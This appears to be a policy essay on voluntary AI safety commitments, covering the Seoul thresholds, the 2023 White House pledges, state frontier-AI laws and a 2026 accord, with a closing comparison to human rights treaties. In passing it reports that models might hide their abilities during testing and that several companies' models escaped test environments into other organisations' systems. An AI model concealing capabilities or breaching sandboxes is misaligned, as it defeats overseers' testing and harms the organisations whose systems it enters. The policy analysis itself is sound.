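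Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that only seven of the twelve policies stated an intention to draw out everything a model can do. Stelling and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced model might hide its abilities during a test, so a company could cross its own threshold without knowing.

METR also found that nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting release and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this measure, six of the twenty signatories had put the full Seoul promise into their own policies by the end of 2025.

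In Seoul the companies had promised to stay below their own thresholds whatever others did, but even these six made their promises conditional. Meta would stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model as dangerous as a competitor's might pass. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released a comparably dangerous model without them, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

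In the companies' defense, precise rules might be worse. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records, but AI developers have nothing like that. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts largely disagreed about what a company should do once a model crosses a threshold. They widely agreed that nobody should rely only on the amount of computing power used in training, a common measure that outsiders can easily check, because companies can get around it and it goes out of date. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that discretion may be pragmatic.

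The threshold promise was therefore achievable in a way that Guterres's treaty deadline was not, because no foreign government could veto it. A company could keep it by setting its limits high or describing them vaguely, and outsiders could seldom show that a company had broken the promise. This falls short of the Seoul text, under which people should be able to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold.

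Companies can also change the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, though the signatories had agreed in Seoul to explain their changes. Revisions are frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them since February 2026. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, had found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful.

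In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again ranked first, with a C+. OpenAI, which had also earned a C+ in the previous edition, got a C, as did Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute grades much that the companies did not promise in Seoul, including current harms, and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so the grades measure general safety practice better than compliance with those commitments.

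Outsiders mostly grade companies' documents because they cannot see what happens inside the companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and names only Anthropic and G42 as having committed to pay for outside reviews of their compliance.

### The letter to Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model and its safety tests, and said that the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) soon reported that the omission appeared to break Google's promises. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused the company in an open letter of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development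 of frontier AI, published the letter.

According to TIME, which saw the letter first, Google published a short model card with a brief section on safety 22 days after releasing the model. It published the detailed results on 28 April, more than a month after the release, and concluded that Gemini had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

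In early April a Google manager said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests, but Google had opened the model to all its free users days before. The letter's signatories replied that calling a public model experimental did not remove the company's obligations. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and independent groups that tested each model, with dates.

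Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks by outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute. The wording of the Seoul commitments gave it a reasonable defence. Companies promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, and to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no deadline for the report. It also does not oblige an American company to involve the British institute, since it refers to "home governments", defined as those of the countries where companies have their headquarters.

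The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the commitments. People can hardly use a safety report to decide whether to trust a model if the report appears a month after they start using the model. The parliamentarians' three demands would have closed the gaps that Google relied on in the Seoul text, which suggests that the text was too loose to settle the dispute.

The letter did get some information out of Google, which had earlier failed to answer a journalist's question about government testing. The company now told TIME that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute, but only after the release, and it named three other outside testers. The admission was awkward because leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) had already cited a Politico story that three of four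 major developers had yet to give the institute the access they had promised.

OpenAI and xAI attracted similar criticism. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, which came out in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was close by (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London). No government had a procedure for hearing the complaint, so the dispute ended with two incompatible statements to the press.

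### What outlived the declarations

The most tangible result of the summits is a set of public bodies that test AI models. After the Bletchley summit, the UK government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million, so Britain would probably have had a similar body without the summit. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada followed in 2024, Canada with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

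The network linking these institutes owes more to the summits. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to create one, and it first met in San Francisco six months later, with nine countries and the EU as members. The aim was modest and depended only on governments that already wanted it.

The institutes survived the change in political mood under new names. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' network also dropped "Safety" from its name. The British institute's work changed less, as it continued testing models for dangerous abilities.

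The International AI Safety Report was planned at Bletchley as a review of the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul. The full report came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, as the ministers in Seoul had anticipated, but their own proposals for thresholds did not appear in the Paris statement. Writing a report needs the consent of far fewer people than setting a limit does. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before governments in New Delhi adopted a declaration that did not contain the word "safety". Its sources include the frameworks that Amazon and Naver wrote after Seoul and SaferAI's evaluation of the companies, so the Seoul pledge also led to evidence for judging it.

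The summits' influence on binding rules is clearest in the EU. The EU's AI Act, which governments and the European Parliament had mostly negotiated before Seoul, imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must write a safety and security framework before releasing a model. The companies had promised this document in Seoul, and it now goes to a regulator, the EU's AI Office. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names Bengio among the chairs who oversaw drafting of its safety chapter.

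The code also fixes some of the defects of the Seoul text. Companies have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. As under the Seoul text, a company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the AI Office can examine that judgement and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

It is harder to say how much of this came from Seoul. The AI Act would have required some kind of code anyway, and several companies already had frameworks the drafters could borrow from. But by the time the drafters began work, sixteen companies had publicly accepted that developers should set thresholds and stop if they could not stay below them. That must have made it harder for those companies to object when a draft code included the same idea.

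### Institutions, or a substitute for rules?

Defenders of the summits can point to the institutes, the scientific report and the frameworks, none of which needed a treaty. Demanding binding rules at Bletchley would probably have lost the support of the United States or China, perhaps both. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments as an important step, though he told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

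Critics fear that governments used the summits in place of those measures, and some evidence supports them. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would seek mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were a historic first. Citing a pledge in answer to a question about a law is one sign of a pre-emption effect. Labour promised a binding AI law a few weeks later but has still not introduced a bill.

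Other governments that took part did legislate. South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, passed an AI law that December, including safety duties for the developers of very large models. The EU signed all four declarations and also applied its AI Act. American states, notably California, have written safety frameworks into law. Signing evidently did not stop governments that wanted rules from making them. In Britain it may have made delay easier, but the ministry's reluctance had other causes, including its wish to stay aligned with Washington.

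A company that ignored its Seoul commitment risked little more than an F grade from The Midas Project. The frameworks changed once the law required them. xAI (2025) states near the beginning of its December 2025 framework that the document complies with California's law. Mistral published no framework by the Seoul deadline or in the rest of that year, but by signing the EU's code it committed to giving the AI Office one. Meta refused to sign the code, but the duties in the AI Act still apply to it.

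## American voluntary commitments on AI, from 2023 to 2026

Ten months before the Seoul summit, the White House obtained a broader set of promises from several of the same companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

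### Eight promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in three pages. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how far anyone outside a company could check them.

| Subject | What the companies promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons | Only what the company publishes about its tests |
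| Information sharing | To share information on risks with other companies and with governments | Membership of a forum, but seldom what members tell each other |
| Model weights | To protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff | Very little |
| Reports of flaws | To reward outsiders who find weaknesses | The published terms of the reward scheme |
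| AI-generated media | To mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | The marks themselves |
| Public reporting | To publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of each major new model | The reports |
| Societal risks | To give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy | The research, but not its priority |
| Society's challenges | To support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Announced projects |

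According to the introduction, companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them. Nobody could guarantee that outcome, but most of the commitments are actions a company can take alone.

The commitments were narrow in scope at first. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model released by then, so these promises did not apply to any model available when the companies signed. A company that later released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 could have skipped the promised tests without breaking the commitments.

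The Biden administration had few other options in the summer of 2023. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, and most bills needed 60 votes in the Senate. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm DWT, noted that any binding rules would take time and that the commitments offered some accountability until then. The commitments also gave Biden something to announce, much as Mayhew's theory of position taking would suggest. But the announcement was more than a statement of opinion, because the companies had accepted specific duties.

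The July text describes the promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls them a bridge to government action. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such regulations, so the promises have no end date.

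Observers immediately noticed gaps in the commitments. Fortune (2023) reported that the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation.

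### Scoring the companies

The most thorough check of whether companies kept these commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

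A company earned a point if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. They judged each company by its flagship model, partly because in September 2023 the White House had changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's best one. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 decisions, covering 16 companies and 30 indicators, and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. All four authors settled the rest together.

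The average score was 53.3 per cent, which the abstract gives as 54 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0 per cent on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, had the six highest scores.

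Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards, so this commitment may matter most for security.

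#### When a company publishes nothing

The study's main weakness is that it treats non-disclosure as non-compliance. A company could score zero because it did nothing or because it fulfilled a commitment without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences.

Undisclosed measures could make a very large difference to the weights score. The five companies that disclosed something earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17 per cent. If the other 11 had taken all three measures without saying so, the true figure would be 41 points, or 85 per cent. Nobody outside the companies can tell where the true figure lies between these two.

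Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but defend scoring only what companies chose to publish. They argue that the commitments were public and prominent, that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and that the method was fair because each company controlled its own score. They accept that complete openness about security could weaken it. But each of the three indicators on model weights had been met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could also disclose something without harming themselves.

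This is a good defence of asking companies for more information, but the scores are still better described as "documented compliance" than as a measure of how companies behave. The low score on model weights shows that the White House created no way to find out whether companies had kept one of their most important promises.

Some of the 11 scores of zero also mean little because the company had little to protect. The White House asked nearly the same of all 16 signatories, including firms that mostly do not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend matching promises to each company's role and publishing clear criteria and evidence for each promise.

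#### Points that came too easily

The scoring can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. The commitment on marking AI-generated media had the highest average score, 92.2 per cent, but eight of the companies made no models that generate sound or images and received full marks by default. Those four points out of 30 added 13 percentage points to each of their totals. Every company also earned a point for taking part in a forum, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the American government's AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which they shared non-public information with the government.

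A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how well a company carried out a commitment. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article marking the first anniversary of the commitments, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. He thought even these schemes arguably complied because the commitment was so vaguely worded. In the later study, OpenAI lost no points for its reward scheme. It may have improved the scheme by then, or the researchers may have accepted a weak one.

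The anniversary article also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the 2023 text mentions this ability. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which might be a precursor to self-copying. According to a whistleblower, OpenAI planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

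Asking the companies directly did not settle much. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described testing, watermarks and the encryption of customers' data, but did not mention the security of model weights. Google responded to each commitment in turn. On weights, it said that it kept its models on its own infrastructure under a company security framework, and pointed to an industry coalition it had helped found, but it did not say how many employees could access the weights.

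None of this shows what the companies would have done without the promises. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. The study suggests that signatories should report within six months on what they changed because of a commitment. Such reports would have provided some evidence of the promises' effect, though companies would have had an incentive to exaggerate it.

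### An executive order that lasted fifteen months

Biden followed the promises with binding rules, as far as he could without Congress. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about their training plans, their red-teaming results and how they protected their model weights. No model was known to have used that much computation in training at the time.

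These duties overlapped with the voluntary commitments on red-teaming and model weights, and the administration presented the order as building on its work with the companies. Under the order, companies could describe their security to officials without revealing it to the public and potential thieves, which addressed the problem that later limited the scoring study. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required regular reports.

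The rule never took effect. Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so Biden could issue it quickly and Trump could cancel it alone. Wang and colleagues note that the repeal did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments. But the binding rule meant to strengthen those commitments was gone, and nobody in government was now asking companies to honour them.

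### Published safety frameworks become a legal duty

State legislatures went further than Congress. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and submit to audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. An analysis by the California Legislature describes SB 53, the bill that followed their report, as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main method. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

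| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

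California's attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), with a maximum of $1 million per violation. A company can be penalised for failing to follow its own published framework, so the state can enforce promises the company wrote for itself. New York can also fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and more for later ones. Its legislature had approved fines ten times as high, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing. Both states reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest of these developers, and negligible for Google.

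The findings that open SB 53 show the clearest link between voluntary promises and these laws. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) records that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as good practice. Legislators used this voluntary practice as an argument for a law, making publication mandatory because not all of the developers reported consistently enough to protect the public.

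The finding concerns frameworks, though, which the companies promised in Seoul but not in 2023. SB 53's reports on new models are closer to the 2023 commitments, which included a promise of public reporting. That promise may have influenced the law, but legislators could have got the idea elsewhere, since several developers had published such reports before 2023. The new duties also leave out much of what the companies promised Biden, such as marking AI-generated media.

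New York and Illinois followed California's example more than the federal government's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented his law as a blueprint for other states. Illinois requires an annual outside audit, which goes beyond anything the companies promised in 2023 or in Seoul.

### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state regulation before SB 53 became law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, after governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

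Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order in December 2025. Its purpose, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was to protect American AI from an inconsistent and costly set of state laws. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. In March 2026 Trump proposed a national legislative framework.

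A president cannot repeal a state law, so these measures depended on judges or Congress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the December order, and Illinois passed its law seven months later. By December 2026, California's law was still in force and New York had opened registration for the companies its law covers.

Overriding state AI laws would have mattered less if Congress had replaced them with federal duties. But in June 2026 Trump signed another order that set up only a voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of AI models before release. Without the state laws, the companies' main safety obligations in the United States would have been their own voluntary commitments.

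### The accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and, in several cases, into other organisations' computer systems. On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the congressional elections, Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration now uses for AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

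Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it calls for:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
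- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these.

Banks use a similar arrangement. Staff who check a control do not report only to the managers who run it, so a manager who wants to hide a failure has to get past several other people. Companies can create all four layers themselves. But they are also supposed to ensure that their models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways, and the incidents of the summer suggest that no developer could yet guarantee that outcome.

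The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

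Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine a company that does not report an incident. It was also meant to guard against too much regulation, and had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*).

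The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026) summarised in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

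### Checking the new promises

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, including some that hardly develop models | 6 companies, most of them leading developers |
| Dates | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Outside scrutiny | Experts take part in testing models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Who receives the results | The public, through reports on major new models | A committee of the company's board |
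| Future law | The promises are a first step towards binding obligations | It may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law |

The accord's dates make it easier to check in one respect. In January 2027, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and any company without one will have missed its deadline. A promise to "prioritize" research can't be checked this way. The smaller group of companies also avoids some of the 2023 mismatches between companies and commitments, although Nvidia mainly makes chips.

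It will be much harder to judge the quality of the audits. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, with no set date for the auditor to finish. Companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial accounting has the same conflict of interest, but there the law sets out who may audit a company and what the auditor must publish. The companies also set their own minimum standards, due in January, so they could choose ones that are easy to meet.

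The 2023 text also called for companies to publish safety evaluations of major new models, whereas the accord's auditors report to the board. A board committee can do more with a frank report than the public can, since it can order managers to fix a problem. But if the reports stay private, researchers who repeat the scoring exercise can count auditors and committees but will learn almost nothing about their findings. The accord therefore partly follows the study's advice on precision and on choosing suitable companies, but largely does not follow its advice on public verification.

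### Did the promises lead to law or delay it?

The strongest evidence that voluntary promises led to law comes from California, where legislators cited voluntary frameworks as a reason for SB 53. Companies can hardly call a requirement unworkable after promising to meet it, which makes it harder for them to oppose. The voluntary commitments may also have kept the law modest. SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies had already agreed to publish, as Downs and his co-authors would expect of an agreement that everyone can accept. But Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a more demanding bill, explains the modesty at least as well.

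The Biden administration described AI companies' voluntary commitments as a bridge to binding rules, and it issued binding rules three months later. It did not get a statute from Congress, but there is little sign that the commitments were the reason. The parties were divided, and Congress had struggled to pass laws on privacy and social media long before any AI company made a pledge.

The Trump administration has used the accord more like a replacement for law, and Sacks's statement may be a sign of the pre-emption effect. But Trump had repealed Biden's order and attacked state laws well before the accord, so his opposition to regulation is probably more a cause of the accord than a result of it.

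Three years of promises do not seem to have reassured the public much. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Experiments on voluntary action by industry are a better guide to whether promises weaken support for a law, because this figure measures only worry.

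State law may also have influenced the companies' promises. Illinois made outside audits compulsory in July 2026, and the companies volunteered for them two months later. The hacking incidents could explain both decisions, but companies that expected to need auditors by 2028 gave up little by promising to hire them sooner. If Congress overrode the Illinois law before the first audit was due, the companies could cite the accord as evidence that the law was unnecessary.

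## Unkept promises across many states: human rights, climate and development goals

Each case so far has involved only a few governments or companies, so their particular circumstances may explain what happened. Human rights treaties allow a broader test. More than a hundred states have ratified the main ones, formally binding themselves to them. Because states ratified in different years and some never did, researchers can make comparisons that single cases don't allow.

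Most of these promises were achievable. A government can stop torturing its prisoners without other countries' consent, for example. The studies are therefore better evidence about the effects of breaking a promise than about the effects of making an impossible one.

### Ratifying without complying

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the proportion of men in parliament. On average, countries that had ratified the UN treaties had better records than those that had not, but often only slightly. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture), parties to the Convention against Torture scored 2.70 and other countries 2.76. In a plain-language summary, Hathaway listed Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the parties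 with well-documented and horrific abuses. Of the governments near the top of her genocide scale, 47 per cent had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with about 50 per cent of governments with no genocide on record.

She then asked whether countries that ratified did better than their wealth, wars, level of democracy and previous year's record would predict. She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices and several that were associated with worse ones. Full democracies were a partial exception. Those that ratified did better than expected on genocide, women in parliament and, if they had accepted an individual complaints procedure, civil liberties, but worse on torture.

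Hathaway's explanation builds on Mayhew's idea of position taking. Since hardly anyone monitors or punishes breaches, a government that ratifies a treaty can get credit without changing its behaviour. That credit may also relieve pressure for more demanding reforms, which would be a pre-emption effect.

### The paradox of empty promises

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and six UN treaties, which cover racial discrimination, economic and social rights, civil and political rights, discrimination against women, torture, and children's rights. They rated each state every year from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression), mainly from the US State Department's annual reports. They used a statistical model to estimate how the rating varied with the number of treaties a state had ratified and the number of international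 non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to, holding constant income, trade, population, democracy and the state's previous rating.

States that had ratified more human rights treaties repressed their people slightly more. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, yet its violations reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. States with more links to international organisations repressed their people less.

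Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". The treaties have no means of enforcement, so governments can ratify them for show, and some may use the respectability they gain as cover for worse abuse. But as more states ratify, any government finds it harder to claim that how it treats its citizens is nobody else's business. Activists can then shame governments that break the treaties and even those that never ratified them.

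The evidence that ratifying human rights treaties worsens repression is weaker than it first looks. The link between ratification and repression was no longer statistically significant once Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for factors that affected all states in a given year. There was still no sign that ratification helped.

The hopeful finding also needs some caution. The model counts memberships in international organisations of every kind, including those unrelated to human rights, and estimates their effect separately from that of the treaties. It shows that countries with more memberships repressed their people less, but not that activists achieved this by quoting a treaty.

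### Where courts and campaigners can use the text

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) concentrated on how people inside a country use human rights treaties, because foreign governments have little to gain from policing how another state treats its own citizens. Ratification can put a reform on the national agenda that would not otherwise be there. Lawyers can cite the treaty in court if judges are independent, and campaigners can use it to recruit supporters and demand change.

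Whether people organise depends on what they could gain and on their chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organising is worthwhile only if the expected gain is more than 1. In a stable democracy, people already have most of the rights in the treaty, so they could gain only 1 more, with a chance of 0.8, for an expected gain of 0.8. In a stable dictatorship, they could gain 10, but with a chance of only 0.01, the expected gain is 0.1. Organising is worthwhile only in the country between the two, where a gain of 6 with a chance of 0.3 gives an expected gain of 1.8.

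Simmons's results broadly fit this reasoning. Ratifying the torture convention was associated with less torture, except in the most stable democracies and dictatorships. Ratifying the women's convention was associated with better access for women and girls to education, jobs and reproductive health care, especially in states without an official religion. Parties to the children's convention reduced child labour. Ratifying the civil and political rights treaty was associated with more religious freedom but made little difference to fair trials. Simmons expected treaties to work least well where compliance might threaten a government's hold on power.

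Her case studies show advocacy groups using the treaties in court. In Israel, a small rights group argued before the Supreme Court that interrogators broke the torture convention by using "moderate physical pressure" on suspects. In 1999 the court ruled that the security service had no legal authority to use such methods. In Colombia, women's groups relied on the women's convention in the case that led to a 2006 ruling allowing abortion when the mother's life is in danger.

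Simmons also tested whether governments are rewarded for ratifying. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2012) describes her work with Richard Nielsen, which looked for increases in aid, trade or foreign investment after ratification and found virtually none. The US State Department did not comment on ratifications in any of the 3,625 daily press briefings it gave from 1991 to 2008. This is a problem for Hathaway's account, which needs an audience that rewards ratification, though that audience may be at home. Simmons found that autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to ratify towards the end of their hold on power. This fits the earlier decision model, in which a leader who will soon leave office has less to fear from a broken promise.

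A survey experiment suggests that an explicit commitment changes what people expect. Simmons asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that a treaty their country had ratified outlawed such abuse. In the United States, 67 per cent of those who read about the treaty answered "yes", compared with 56 per cent of those who did not. In Colombia, the figures were 50 and 37 per cent. Most respondents were students and academics, who may take treaties more seriously than other people.

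### Why the studies disagree

States choose whether to ratify a treaty, so those that ratify may already have differed from those that don't. Comparing the two groups can therefore give a wrong estimate of the treaty's effect, an error called selection bias. If states join only treaties they would have kept anyway, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued, a treaty that changes nothing will look effective. Selection bias can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, because a government criticized for torture has a particular reason to ratify.

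Suppose a treaty cuts torture by 10 per cent wherever it applies. Five states with 100 cases a year each join, and five states with 50 cases each stay out. Afterwards the members have 90 cases each and the others still have 50, so someone who simply compared the two groups could conclude that the treaty made torture 80 per cent more common. Hathaway controlled for many differences between states but acknowledged that she could not rule out this kind of effect.

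Later researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Comparing each state with itself.** In the example, the members' fall from 100 cases to 90 would become visible. Simmons did this with her statistical controls for each country. The method goes wrong if a new government ratifies the treaty and separately decides to stop torture, because the treaty then gets the credit.
- **Finding an outside reason for ratifying.** Simmons had found that governments tend to follow their neighbours, and that some legal systems make ratification more difficult. She used such influences to isolate the part of ratification that had little to do with a government's own attitude to rights. This works only if the influences do not affect rights in some other way. Democracy spreading through a region, for instance, could encourage neighbouring governments both to ratify and to stop torturing.
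- **Matching states with similar preferences.** Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, inferred governments' preferences from the treaties they had joined and compared like with like. He found a benefit from the women's convention but no clear benefit from the treaties on torture and on civil and political rights.
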